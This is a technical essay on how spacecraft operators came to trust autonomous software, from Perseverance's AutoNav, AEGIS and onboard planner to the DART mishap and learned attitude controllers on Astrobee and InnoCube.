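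Perseverance now drives far enough that people often see the ground only after the rover has crossed it. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rover covered 5,063 metres in about a month in spring 2022. Its longest drive without human review was 699.9 metres, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*. After each drive, operators assess the data the rover sends back before they plan the next one.

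How much of this driving counts as autonomous depends on the definition. Perseverance passed 45.22 kilometres on 11 October 2026, a record for any vehicle on another world, and Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026) puts AutoNav's share at about 90%, against 5% for the older rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, also write that over 90% of driving has been autonomous. Their own breakdown by mode, up to December 2025, gives a lower figure for drives in which the rover could choose its path:

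| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Finds its own way around obstacles and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Follows the path sent from Earth and stops at an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth and ignores its own terrain analysis | 9,911 m | 23.4% |

The higher figure probably includes drives on which the rover mapped the terrain but followed a path sent from Earth. When the rover had driven about 30 kilometres, such drives made up 15% of the distance, and adding them to the first two rows gives about 91%. The 75% figure is more useful for judging operator authority because it measures how often people let the software choose where to go.

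### Slopes, sand and featureless ground

Engineers know the rover's weight, suspension and ground clearance, so they can calculate whether it will tip or scrape its belly on a given surface, but they can't predict from a picture how the soil will behave. To allow for this, the operators set AutoNav's tilt limit at 16 degrees at landing, based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. The limit was adequate for nearly all driving on the crater floor during the first three years. From March to May 2024, the rover reached steeper and rockier ground and could not use AutoNav at all.

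The team responded by relaxing the limits. According to Maimone and colleagues, Monte Carlo studies, which repeat a simulation many times with randomly varied conditions, showed that changes such as a higher tilt limit would not harm overall performance. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that by October 2026, thousands of simulations had led the team to raise the tilt limit to 24 degrees and cut the required belly clearance to 20 centimetres. The operators still had no paths to read in advance. They gave the software more freedom by changing numerical limits, and they based the changes on simulation and driving experience.

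The rover project kept its testing requirement even when it was inconvenient. The new software was due to fly in August 2025, but engineers had removed motors from the full-size test rover on Earth for another test, and the driving tests ran late. The project allowed the new version to fly with its untested driving features switched off. Deep Space 1's managers had made a similar choice when they refused the patch for Remote Agent.

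Soil remained the weak point. In autumn 2024 Perseverance began to climb Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. Planners expected an easy climb because the ground looked like terrain that rovers had crossed before, but the soil gave very little grip and many drives stopped early. At Midtoya, a very sandy area on the western side of the crater rim, slip exceeded 94%, so a hundred metres of wheel motion would have moved the rover less than six metres. The science team gave up on Midtoya and went elsewhere. People had studied the route to Summerland Trail in advance and misjudged it, so reading a path beforehand would not have caught this error either.

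Operators did not need to foresee the slip to keep the rover safe. Perseverance measures its own progress by visual odometry, which compares successive pictures of the ground, and it stops if the slip passes the limit. It then stays where it is until operators have worked out what to do. Visual odometry can fail where the ground has too few features to track. This happened on a 75-metre stretch on the way to Lookout Hill in late 2024, which accounts for 42% of all the mission's visual odometry failures up to December 2025.

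To get across, the planners switched off the standard response to these failures and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They did so because the ground had proved firm and the rover is mechanically able to free itself even after its wheels have turned through 20 metres without progress. The operators thus replaced one safeguard with a distance limit that they could justify from known physics and the vehicle's design.

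Other hazards were missing from the software's model. NASA's Trosper told The Robot Report that AutoNav on Curiosity, the previous rover, did not avoid the sharp rocks that punctured its wheels. The rocks were too small to be classed as obstacles, so the software could follow all its rules and still damage the rover.

Uncertainty about the rover's position also limits how far it can drive without human help. In February 2026 Perseverance first used a program that compares its pictures with an orbital map to correct its estimate of its position. The program runs on a commercial processor with no radiation protection, and the team had found at least 46 unreliable bits in the processor's memory. The rover therefore accepts an answer only if two runs of the program agree to within about 10 centimetres. This check will catch random memory errors but not an error in the map, which would produce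 the same wrong answer both times.

### Choosing rocks for a laser

AEGIS is a program that picks scientific targets. After a drive, a rover may have hours of daylight and power left before the operators see where it has arrived. AEGIS takes a picture with the navigation cameras, finds the outlines of rocks, discards unsuitable ones and ranks the rest by properties such as size, brightness, shape and distance. The rover then points an instrument at the best targets. On Perseverance the instrument is SuperCam, whose laser turns tiny spots of rock into plasma so that scientists can identify the elements in them.

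Pointing SuperCam too close to the Sun or firing its laser at the rover itself could damage the hardware. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes two layers of protection. AEGIS rejects targets in unsafe directions, using the actual position of the arm and suspension. The rover's ordinary flight software independently blocks any unsafe pointing or firing command, whether it comes from AEGIS or from people. If the arm or the wheels have moved since AEGIS chose a target, the rover doesn't use that target.

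Before bringing AEGIS to Perseverance, JPL had tried it on Opportunity in 2010 and had used it routinely on Curiosity since 2016. The team tested it again for Perseverance, in software and on the full-size test rover, and introduced it in stages. After several trials on Mars between March and May 2022, the team put a basic version into use, and operators got adjustable settings only in February 2023.

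Before each use of AEGIS, operators choose where to point the camera, check a few settings and make sure that no planned movement would invalidate the targets. They don't see the target before the laser fires. Afterwards, scientists examine the results as they would those from targets they picked themselves. In one 83-sol drive, AEGIS chose 56 of the 112 rocks and soils that SuperCam measured. By 11 May 2026, according to JPL, it had selected 293 targets on Perseverance and 596 on Curiosity.

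JPL reports that over 93% of the targets AEGIS chose in its first year on Curiosity were the kind of material scientists preferred, compared with an expected 24% for pointing the instrument blindly. Blind pointing is easy to beat, but the comparison is fair because people could not have chosen targets in those hours. AEGIS's mistakes do little harm. It sometimes picks soil between rocks or finds no target, and once a picture taken towards the Sun left it with nothing usable.

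JPL also says that no AEGIS command on Perseverance has ever triggered the flight software's own protections. This is good evidence that AEGIS's internal checks work. But it also means that these commands have never tested the flight software's protections in flight, so confidence in those protections has to rest on other evidence.

### DART, 2005

Three months before Deep Impact hit its comet, a NASA spacecraft called DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) collided with a satellite it was supposed to approach and then leave. Orbital mechanics is very well understood, so the mission is a hard test of the idea that known physics can replace a readable plan. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* summarizes the investigation board's findings.

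DART launched on 15 April 2005 to meet MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite, and to spend a day manoeuvring around it without help from the ground. It was to navigate by GPS and, close to the target, by a laser sensor. Less than 11 hours into the mission, it collided with MUBLCOM. Both spacecraft survived, but DART met none of its 14 objectives for close-range operations.

Most of the software was a timed sequence of fixed commands reused from a launch rocket, so people could have read the planned manoeuvres before launch. The faults were in the navigation that supplied the spacecraft's position.

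DART's main GPS receiver gave a speed wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. The navigation filter normally did not use this value, but whenever its estimate and the measured position differed too much, it discarded the estimate and restarted from the receiver's figures, including the wrong speed. The filter's gain, which sets how much each measurement corrects the estimate, was also too low, so the estimate drifted away again and the filter restarted about every three minutes.

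A simplified example with invented gains shows how the two faults combined. Suppose the speed error moves the estimated position 0.6 metres further from the true one every second, and the filter removes a fixed fraction of the gap, the gain, each second. The gap stops growing at about 5 metres if the gain is 10%, and at about 60 metres if it is 1%.

The erroneous estimates made DART fire its thrusters far too often and use up its propellant. They also made it miss a spherical waypoint, 6.3 metres in radius, by less than 2 metres. Passing through the sphere would have switched on the laser sensor's distance measurements. Without them, DART could steer accurately towards MUBLCOM but could not determine how far away it was. When the two craft collided, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation software estimated that the satellite was 130 metres away and that they were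 moving apart.

Simulation should have exposed this, but the simulated receiver measured speed perfectly. Most of the team did not know that the navigation software used the receiver's speed measurements, so nobody had a reason to put the error into the simulator. Engineers had also lowered the gain shortly before launch and, under pressure to keep the launch date, never tested the change with the flight hardware and software. The board showed afterwards that the original gain would have broken the cycle. It recommended that NASA check its simulators as rigorously as its flight software. The simulations used the correct laws of motion, but the bounds they gave were reliable only if the assumptions about the sensor were correct.

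DART's collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same navigation data as the rest of the software, so it reacted to the same wrong distance. The board recommended that future rendezvous spacecraft carry collision sensing completely independent of their main navigation sensors. EO-1's fault protection, which relied on the camera's own temperature, had met this standard.

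Operators noticed DART's navigation problems and then its excessive fuel use, but they could not intervene because the spacecraft had no means of receiving commands. Its designers thought this appropriate for a demonstration of autonomy. A stop command might have ended the approach in time, although stopping is harder in orbit than on Mars, where a rover stays put once its motors stop. DART would have kept drifting after cutting its thrusters, so it would also have needed a safe way to back off.

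Operators can do without reading the plan if a wrong choice leads to a stop they can recover from, as it usually does for Perseverance and AEGIS. If they cannot intervene, as in the impactor's last minutes, they need error bounds tested against realistic sensor faults and a mission whose failure would be acceptable. NASA had accepted DART as a cheap, high-risk experiment, but by launch it cost $110 million and had become a prominent part of the agency's exploration plans. The board found that DART's risk management had not kept pace with these changes.

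## What operators have asked to be able to read, from 2005

A program that schedules a rover's whole day determines much more than one that picks its path, including when to warm the motors, when to sleep and whether the battery can support another activity. Missions took longer to accept such programs. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, recount that in 2007 the project operating Spirit and Opportunity considered flying both AEGIS and CASPER, the planner that already ran EO-1. It approved AEGIS and turned down CASPER. Curiosity's designers also evaluated an onboard scheduler and left it out.

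Hazelrig and colleagues give no reasons for these refusals, but Freed, Bonasso and colleagues had already tried to explain managers' reluctance in *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems* (2005).

### The 2005 diagnosis

Freed and colleagues, who worked at three NASA centres, wrote that most mission managers saw intelligent control as an unacceptable risk and chose not to fly it. They found the managers' reasons understandable. The software made complicated decisions that were hard to inspect, so managers could not easily judge it, and it lacked a history of use. Some of it came from research groups that needed to publish new work, and was unlikely to meet flight standards. The rest was custom-built, so the mission that ordered it would be the first to use it.

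The paper's examples are mostly symbolic systems like Remote Agent, so readable plans and models had not been enough to make their decisions easy to inspect.

Freed and colleagues put most weight on long use as perhaps the most effective source of trust in complex software. Aircraft makers can test automation on many flights, with pilots ready to take over. Space missions fly too rarely for that, so the paper recommends proving the software in other applications first. Another remedy was to use the verification methods that Ames had tried on Remote Agent and K9.

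Another request was for domain models that experts can read. Software researchers had written the models for Deep Space 1 with help from spacecraft engineers, and needed many rounds to get them right. Freed and colleagues wanted planners to accept the notations engineers already used, such as state diagrams, so that the people who knew the hardware could write the models themselves. As in Pecheur's proposal, each new mission would then only have to check its model. They expected this to be easier than checking code because experts could read and criticise the model. They conceded that nobody had yet tried the whole approach on a full-scale mission.

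Their last remedy was to widen autonomy in small steps. The table lists the steps they imagined, with examples adapted from the crater sequence.

| Step | What the software may decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When to start each activity | Take the pictures as soon as the turn ends |
| Order | Which activity comes first | Contact Earth before photographing the crater |
| Method | Which set of actions to use for a goal | Take eight pictures at once or in two sets |
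| Goals | Which goals to pursue or abandon | Skip the crater to save power |
| Interruption | When to pause, resume or insert activities | Pause a transmission to take the pictures |

The steps let managers gain experience at one level before they give up control at the next. They do not make the software more readable, because each one makes it more adaptable and its behaviour harder to predict.

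### Water recovery at Johnson Space Center

Freed and colleagues illustrate the value of long use with a test at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a program called 3T controlled equipment being developed to recycle water for astronauts. 3T had a planner, an executive and a layer of simple controllers that operated about 200 sensors, pumps, valves and other devices.

Freed and colleagues report that 3T ran unattended for 6,684 of the test's 6,768 hours, or nearly 99%. This figure probably measures how long the software ran without someone taking over. It can't measure how long nobody was there, because for the first three months the engineers kept a person on duty overnight to watch the control system. Their decision to leave the system alone at night after those three months is better evidence of trust.

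By then the engineers had reasons for confidence. 3T had controlled parts of life-support equipment in tests over the previous four years. The engineers could also operate individual pumps and valves manually, or stop automatic control of one subsystem while the rest kept running. Later in the test, they had to clean some tubes by hand, which lowered the pressure and triggered an automatic shutdown. The 3T team added a control that suspended the automatic shutdown for twenty minutes and then restored it.

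The worst failures came from the centre's network rather than poor plans. About every six weeks, corrupt data from the network cut the executive off from the simple controllers, and the pumps and valves stayed at their last settings. In one case a pump pushed air into a filter bed, which the staff had to repack. In another, high-pressure air ruined a set of membranes. The team then programmed the controllers to put their equipment into a protected state if they received nothing from the executive for a few minutes, which prevented further damage from network failures.

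Once the engineers trusted 3T, they stopped watching it, so when something broke, they took a long time to work out what had happened. To help them diagnose faults, the 3T team gave them diagrams of the equipment with current readings, searchable logs and descriptions of the control logic. The engineers got most of these aids after they had handed over control.

The lesson for spacecraft is limited because the engineers could walk into the laboratory and repair the equipment, and because several people who wrote the paper had helped to build or apply 3T.

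### Why a planner's choices need explaining

The best argument for readability is that a planner can mask faults. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument in its report on a two-year JPL study of how operators would work with onboard planners.

With a stored command sequence, operators can predict the spacecraft's condition closely. If the measurements match the prediction, they have good reason to think that all went well. A planner weakens this check, because a small change in temperature or battery charge can lead to a very different but still correct day of activity. The planner can also work around a deteriorating subsystem, leaving no obvious sign of the problem.

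If a battery slowly lost capacity on a spacecraft running a stored sequence, the charge would fall below the prediction and operators would notice. A planner might instead drop one low-priority picture a day to keep the charge above its minimum. This would break no flight rule, so a safety monitor would report nothing and operators would have no reason to use the off switch. They would find the fault only if they asked why the pictures were missing.

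Castano and colleagues conclude that operators need to know which activities ran, what state the spacecraft was in, and why the planner chose those activities at that time. Power and thermal engineers need the same information, because the planner's choices determine how their subsystems behave.

Their survey of existing tools covers programs that draft plans, check flight rules and plot telemetry, and one that overlays Perseverance's computed paths on a terrain map. They found that these tools did not meet all the needs, and designed others. Before transmission, operators would enter goals and priorities, describe what might vary, and run many simulations. A display would group the simulated outcomes and show how likely each group was. Afterwards, a reconstruction tool would show what the planner had scheduled, compare the conditions it had expected with the real ones, and identify the simulations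 closest to what had happened.

Castano and colleagues tested the design with spacecraft operators over several days. Using mock-ups of the tools, the operators commanded an imaginary spacecraft touring Neptune and its moon Triton, and analysed what it had done on successive flybys. Castano and colleagues report that the operators could command it effectively and interpret its decisions confidently. Earlier user studies had also suggested a new job, the "autonomy engineer", who would explain the planner's behaviour in terms familiar to the rest of the team.

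The exercise is weak evidence that the tools work. The paper doesn't give the number of operators or describe a comparison with a team that lacked the tools. It also doesn't report how often operators interpreted a decision correctly, which matters because an operator can be confident and wrong. The people who judged the tools had also designed them.

### Perseverance's onboard planner

An onboard planner took over Perseverance's daily schedule on 5 October 2023, more than two and a half years after landing. Parjan and Gaines (2024) explain in *In OBP We Trust* that until then a master sequence had started every activity at a fixed time. To be safe, operators allowed more time and energy than an activity was likely to need. On Curiosity, activities took on average 28% less time than planned, and the rover could not use the time left over.

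Operators now send a plan file, which they prepare with an editing program on the ground. It lists up to 100 activities with their priorities, permitted times and expected use of resources, along with rules such as "take these pictures only after the drive has finished". People still decide what happens inside each activity. The planner schedules the activities in order of priority, giving each a time that satisfies the constraints, and never moves one it has already scheduled. This can produce a worse schedule, but it saves time on a slow computer that the planner shares with other flight software.

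A second program acts as an executive, starting an activity early if the previous one has finished and the hardware is warm enough, or delaying it if necessary. The planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and at regular intervals.

Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, counts 10,688 scheduling runs over 656 sols, or about 16 per sol. Operators sent 384 plans in that time, so each plan they approved led to an average of about 28 schedules on Mars. Nobody could have read those schedules before the rover acted on them.

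### Approving a plan that will change

Operators see a forecast from Copilot, a ground program that uses the same scheduling algorithms as the rover to show roughly how the day should go. But the forecast may leave out an activity someone wanted, and the schedule does not show why.

Suppose a weather measurement has first priority, takes an hour and can run at any time between 10:00 and 13:00. A picture has second priority, also takes an hour, and can only be taken in the light between 10:00 and 11:00. The rover can't do both at once. The planner schedules the measurement at 10:00, which leaves no time for the picture. Both would fit if the measurement started at 11:00, but the planner does not go back to move it. A scientist reading the schedule would see that the picture was missing, but not why.

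*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes a tool called Crosscheck that displays the schedule and explains such omissions. In this case, the team could forbid the measurement before 11:00 or give the picture a higher priority. Crosscheck's developers called a tool of this kind essential for building confidence and trust, but they were writing before the rover had landed, about what they expected operators to need. Crosscheck also explains a schedule made on the ground, which the rover may change.

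The Perseverance team first intended to simulate many possible versions of each day and guard against the bad ones. Hazelrig and colleagues write that it now simulates the most likely version, sends the plan and deals with real problems as they come up. The team can justify this because the constraints leave the planner few ways to rearrange a day. It cannot choose, for example, between a day of driving and a day of drilling. Fault protection and other checks on the rover remain in place. Castano and colleagues wanted operators to study many simulated outcomes because their hypothetical spacecraft would face far more uncertainty at Neptune. On Perseverance, restricting the planner's scope removed much of the need for those simulations.

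Parjan and Gaines attribute operators' trust to verification and validation. Their team tested 154 requirements and found 57 anomalies, which it fixed in the software or worked around, for example with a new flight rule. The testers had hundreds of sols of real plans to draw on and converted some of them for the new planner. Parjan and Gaines both worked on the planner and its tests, so they had reason to credit the testing.

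The introduction of Mars 2020's Simple Planner followed the gradual approach that Freed and colleagues had recommended. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes three trials on Mars. In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about half an hour and ran only dummy activities. By the third, it ran real activities for a whole sol. More than 150 staff attended training sessions, and the operations team rehearsed with the full-size test rover on Earth. The planner's first version could change when activities ran but not their order. The second, complete by May 2024, could also reorder them, extend drives and add optional activities if time and energy allowed.

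Waldram writes that operators came to trust the planner when they had got used to writing constraints, the developers had confirmed that the ground model encoded these correctly, and the mission was saving time and energy. Waldram does not mention explanations here. Hazelrig and colleagues similarly say that operations leads needed time to see for themselves how the system worked.

The team would consider going back to master sequences if planning shifts stayed too long, staff needed too many workarounds, the simulator left a gap in checking commands, or the rover's heating did not work as expected. The criteria did not include being unable to explain the planner's choices. By September 2025 the rover had returned to master sequences only for special periods, such as software updates, recovery from safe mode, and times when the Sun blocked communication with Mars. In a later talk with the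 same title, Chien (2026) puts the planner's record at over 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025.

### Working out what the planner did

Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, describe the tools for reconstructing a decision. The rover sends down a summary of the whole schedule, including each activity's status and the conditions before and after the planner ran. This is much more than EO-1 could transmit, but sending every step the planner took would still use too much of the radio link. Engineers who need those steps can get a full trace by running the same scheduling code on the ground from the conditions the rover recorded.

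For about the first six months, the team also had a planner expert on duty, who checked the plan file before transmission and afterwards worked out what had run. The job closely resembled that of Castano's autonomy engineer. It was meant to be temporary, and other engineers then took over its duties, which suggests that people could learn to interpret the planner without a permanent specialist.

In their slides, Hazelrig and colleagues, some of whom represented operations while JPL developed the planner, write that it seems like "a magic black box" when things go well. When it fails, they write, experienced operators can't identify the cause or return to normal as quickly as they could after a simple command error. The slides describe a sense of helplessness that people tolerate only because the benefits are large.

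Operators made this complaint even though the planner's method is simple enough to explain in a paragraph. They expected it to choose sensibly, for instance by scheduling activities for times when less heating would be needed, but it usually starts them as early as the constraints allow. Hazelrig and colleagues responded by teaching operators to expect this and giving them a ground-based way to optimise energy use. Other surprises came from workarounds in the heating software that reduced safety margins without showing this to users, which sometimes made the rover seem to break the laws of physics.

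Operators therefore needed in practice to understand the planner after it had acted. This use of readability has the most support, because the evidence comes from people who dealt with the failures and agrees with what happened in the water-recovery test. Operators mostly needed to predict the planner's usual behavior and find the cause of a surprise. The slides don't report how long diagnosis took or how often the tools gave the right answer.

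### What scientists accepted

The planner's team told scientists that the rover might change the times of their activities, but that the scientists would still decide what it did and when it was allowed to do it. Scientists could rely on this promise about their authority without knowing how the planner worked.

Scientists also accepted some loss of precision. When several activities shared a block, the team at first let the block run only at times that suited all of them, because it feared breaking promises to the instrument teams. The instrument teams found this rule too strict and agreed to a looser one that should still work nearly all the time.

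Waldram quotes a scientist who wrote that "'optional' is our friend" after an optional activity, filming dust devils, ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them. This is one favourable remark, chosen by someone who worked on the planner. Chien's informal count, in which the rover completed 96% of optional activities over more than 300 sols, gives it some support. Both concern results, and neither suggests that scientists wanted to read the planner's reasoning.

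### Correcting the domain model

The readable model was useful when something went wrong, because engineers could find and change the part responsible. Waldram lists 25 incident reports connected with the new system between October 2023 and early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Six involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes most of these to the heating data that people prepare for the planner, and only one and a half to the planner's own software, counting a shared cause as half.

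People had to review these heating data by hand, a step Waldram calls error-prone. Reading did not catch everything, just as operators on EO-1 had missed mistakes in the domain model despite tabletop reviews. The team responded by automating more of the protection. According to Chien, if a heated activity can slip by less than fifteen minutes, the ground software adds a helper activity that starts twenty minutes earlier, so that the hardware is warm in time.

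Hazelrig and colleagues also admit that the mission uses three different models of the rover's power supply and has not reconciled them. An engineer can read each one but must compare their predictions with the rover's measurements to find out which is right.

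## Learned systems in spacecraft operations, 2025–2026

Engineers can find out why Perseverance's onboard planner dropped an activity by running the same code on the ground and following its steps. In December 2025 the rover followed two routes generated by a neural network trained on text and images, whose steps engineers can't follow in this way. But the routes were ordinary lists of points, and people had time to check them before transmission. Other learned systems have steered spacecraft directly, without anyone reviewing their commands first.

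### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

JPL's drivers normally study the terrain and lay out a route as waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these two drives JPL gave the job to Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the procedure. JPL's engineers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, data and experience from years of driving. The model analysed overhead images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, assessed its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based language that engineers first developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

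According to JPL, the images came from HiRISE, the high-resolution camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, and the slope data came from digital elevation models. The AI model used both to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and to generate a continuous path. Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

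The two drives come to about 46 ten-metre segments, few enough for a driver to compare each one with the images. A driver can see that a segment enters a boulder field without knowing why the model drew it there.

### What the drivers changed and what the teams credit

Anthropic reports that the drivers made only minor changes and gives one example. Ground-level images, which the model had not received, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the drivers split the route more precisely there.

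This small correction is the best evidence in the case for a readable route. The drivers could make it because the draft consisted of positions they could compare with a second set of images. AutoNav, the rover's hazard avoidance system, does not detect sand, so it would not have corrected the route. The slip limit would probably have stopped the rover if its wheels had lost grip, but only after it had driven into the ripples. Neither account reports that the simulator flagged the corridor.

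JPL announced that the model created the route without input from human route planners, using the same imagery and data that they rely on. Read literally, both statements conflict with Anthropic's account of the corridor. They are consistent with it if JPL was referring to the first draft of the route and to the orbital data. Anthropic's account of the corrections is more believable, because a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product's work.

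JPL says the simulation was meant to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software, while Anthropic says it checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards. Anthropic adds that the team uses the same simulation every day, so the check was not specific to learned software. The figure of 500,000 counts the quantities the engineers tracked, not the ways the drive might have gone wrong. The simulation also covered only the ground in its terrain model, and the mission had already misjudged real soil at Summerland Trail.

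JPL credits the simulator and does not mention the drivers' review, while Anthropic credits both. Neither credits any explanation from the model. The model's assessment of its own draft may have improved the route, but what a model writes about its work is not a record of the computation behind it, and neither account says anyone relied on the assessment.

AutoNav was a further safeguard during the drive. The waypoints set the general course, but the rover still chose its way between them, so its safe arrival is weak evidence that the draft alone was safe. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines on an orbital image. JPL also published an animation of the 10 December drive in which black lines mark the paths the rover was considering. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the tool behind the animation,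 Caspian, shows drivers why the rover chose one path over the others. Drivers had no similar explanation for the waypoints.

All of this comes from statements by JPL and Anthropic, which ran the demonstration together. Kuthunur's Space.com article, *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, relays JPL's account without an independent check. Neither organisation says how many waypoints the drivers moved or how long their review took, so the engineers' estimate that the method will halve planning time is still a forecast. Loupia's August 2026 article, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, still described AI route preparation as something NASA was testing.

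### Learned judgements about images

A mistake by EO-1's learned image classifier could at worst waste an image. Researchers now propose using learned software to judge whether the ground ahead will support a rover's wheels, where a mistake would matter more. AutoNav assesses the ground by its shape, so it can rate soft sand as safe.

*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) presents a data set that pairs Perseverance's camera images with measurements of slip, tilt and suspension angles from about 500 sols and 45 kilometres of driving. A network that had already learned general features from other images was trained on this data to learn which kinds of ground went with which measurements. The measurements serve as labels, so nobody has to label the terrain by hand. The data probably lack examples of ground that looked dangerous, because operators kept the rover away from it. The researchers tested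 the network on a rover on Earth with Perseverance's weight and mobility.

*OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) uses no Mars training. It gives a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, a written description of ground that a rover can cross. The model scores every pixel of a single camera image against the description. Software then projects the scores onto the ground and converts them into speeds, and a planner looks for the quickest path.

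Suppose the network gives a patch of sand half the speed score of the bedrock around it. Crossing ten metres of sand then counts as taking as long as driving twenty metres on rock, so the planner will choose any route over rock shorter than twenty metres. An engineer could see the sand's lower score on the speed map, but not why the network gave it. On Mars, nobody would see the map before the rover drove. If the network mistook sand for rock, the planner would send the rover straight across, and the slip limit would again have to stop it.

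Ku and colleagues used the method to drive a real rover indoors and on rough ground outdoors. They also tested it in simulations of Mars and Moon rovers, with 200 computer-generated terrains, and on real planetary images. These tests support the method's technical promise but provide little evidence yet of what a mission's operators would accept.

### Learned controllers in orbit

In reinforcement learning, a network controls a simulated vehicle and receives a numerical reward for approaching the goal. Over many trials, a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase that reward. Engineers then freeze the network and load it into the real vehicle. Such controllers issue a new command every second or so, too often for a person to approve each one.

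Satellite teams have mostly started with attitude control, which turns a spacecraft without changing its orbit. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) suggests they did so because attitude control has three degrees of freedom instead of six, which makes training simpler, and because mistakes are easier to survive. Poor pointing can reduce power or interrupt communication, but Hobbs and colleagues consider those risks manageable compared with errors in moving the spacecraft from place to place.

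*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early plan to test a learned controller on OPS-SAT, a small European Space Agency satellite. Although the network would only have adjusted the signals of a conventional controller, the complete system ran only in simulation and ground tests.

Two later projects did reach space in 2025.

| | Astrobee, May | InnoCube, October to December |
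|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Cube-shaped robot inside the International Space Station | 4.2 kg satellite |
| Permitted actions | Force and torque for the robot's fans | Torque on three reaction wheels |
| Time limit | About seven minutes for the whole test | 15 minutes per unsupervised experiment |
| What ended learned control early | Position error above a threshold | Rotation or wheel speed above a limit |
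| Fallback | The robot's standard controller, which held its position | No commands at all, then wheels off |
| Result | Eight manoeuvres, including one failed docking | All 13 manoeuvres in the two main experiments ended within one degree of the target |

### Astrobee and a fallback that worked

NASA keeps three Astrobee robots on the International Space Station, each a cube about 30 centimetres wide that flies using electric fans. On 27 May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced the part of one robot's software that calculates force and torque with a learned network and left the rest unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* (Winget, 2025), the laboratory's own announcement, reports that three young scientists did the work in three months.

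Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, had no evidence that their reinforcement-learning network would do better than the standard controller. In a simulation of the station, the network finished undocking with larger errors in position and orientation than the standard controller. At NASA's Ames Research Center, a ground copy of Astrobee floating on air bearings over a granite table drifted sideways under the network's control but stayed within Astrobee's limits for success. The team also confirmed there that the flight computer could run the network.

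On the station the robot undocked, rotated twenty degrees each way and moved half a metre. A companion paper, *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025), reports that it fell slightly short of its half-metre target when undocking, again within the accepted margin.

The first attempt to dock failed. The robot's error detection found that the robot was too far from where it should have been, and the software automatically returned control to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded even though the station had lost its link to the ground.

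Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause from their data. They suspect that the station's movement caused an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. If so, the fallback gave less protection than it appeared to, because the standard controller relies on the same estimate. A larger error could have made both controllers act wrongly, much as DART's collision avoidance used the same faulty distance as its navigation. Still, the safeguard had to act in flight and did, which the InnoCube experiments cannot show about theirs.

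### InnoCube and the Safety Cage

The University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin built InnoCube, which reached orbit in January 2025, to test other technologies. The Würzburg team began its attitude control project after the satellite's design was complete. Every second, the learned controller received 39 numbers, including the satellite's rotation, how far it was pointing from its target and its wheel speeds, and returned three wheel torques. Its network had three hidden layers of 64 units each. The final round of training covered a billion one-second steps, about 32 years of simulated flight, with the satellite's mass distribution and other conditions varied so that the network would not depend on exact values.

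A separate part of the flight software, the Safety Cage, compared the satellite's telemetry with limits that operators could change by command. The project tightened these limits before the first test. The satellite could turn at no more than 20 degrees per second about any axis, because faster rotation would strain its flexible antennas. The software also cut off any command that would have applied too much torque or spun a wheel too fast. The wheel speed limits were first 1,000, 1,000 and 500 revolutions per minute, and later 1,500, 1,500 and 700, while the physical maximum was 16,400.

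These caps on wheel speed let engineers calculate the fastest rotation the network could cause. When a wheel speeds up, the satellite turns the other way, at a rate that depends on the wheel's speed and the ratio of their moments of inertia. With the values Djebko and colleagues give, a satellite starting at rest with its wheels stopped could reach about 12 degrees per second around either of its two wide axes, and about 24 around its long axis, which is easier to turn. The wheel caps alone therefore kept rotation around the two wide axes below the limit of 20 degrees per second, but the long axis also needed the check on rotation.

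If the satellite broke a limit, the Safety Cage would switch off the controller and send no further commands to the wheels or magnetic coils. After a set period it would cut power to the wheels. The team chose this passive fallback because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and gains power even while tumbling. Many spacecraft could not safely do this, including any that must keep an antenna or a single solar panel pointed. Switching off spinning wheels can itself make the satellite rotate, but the caps on wheel speed also limited that rotation.

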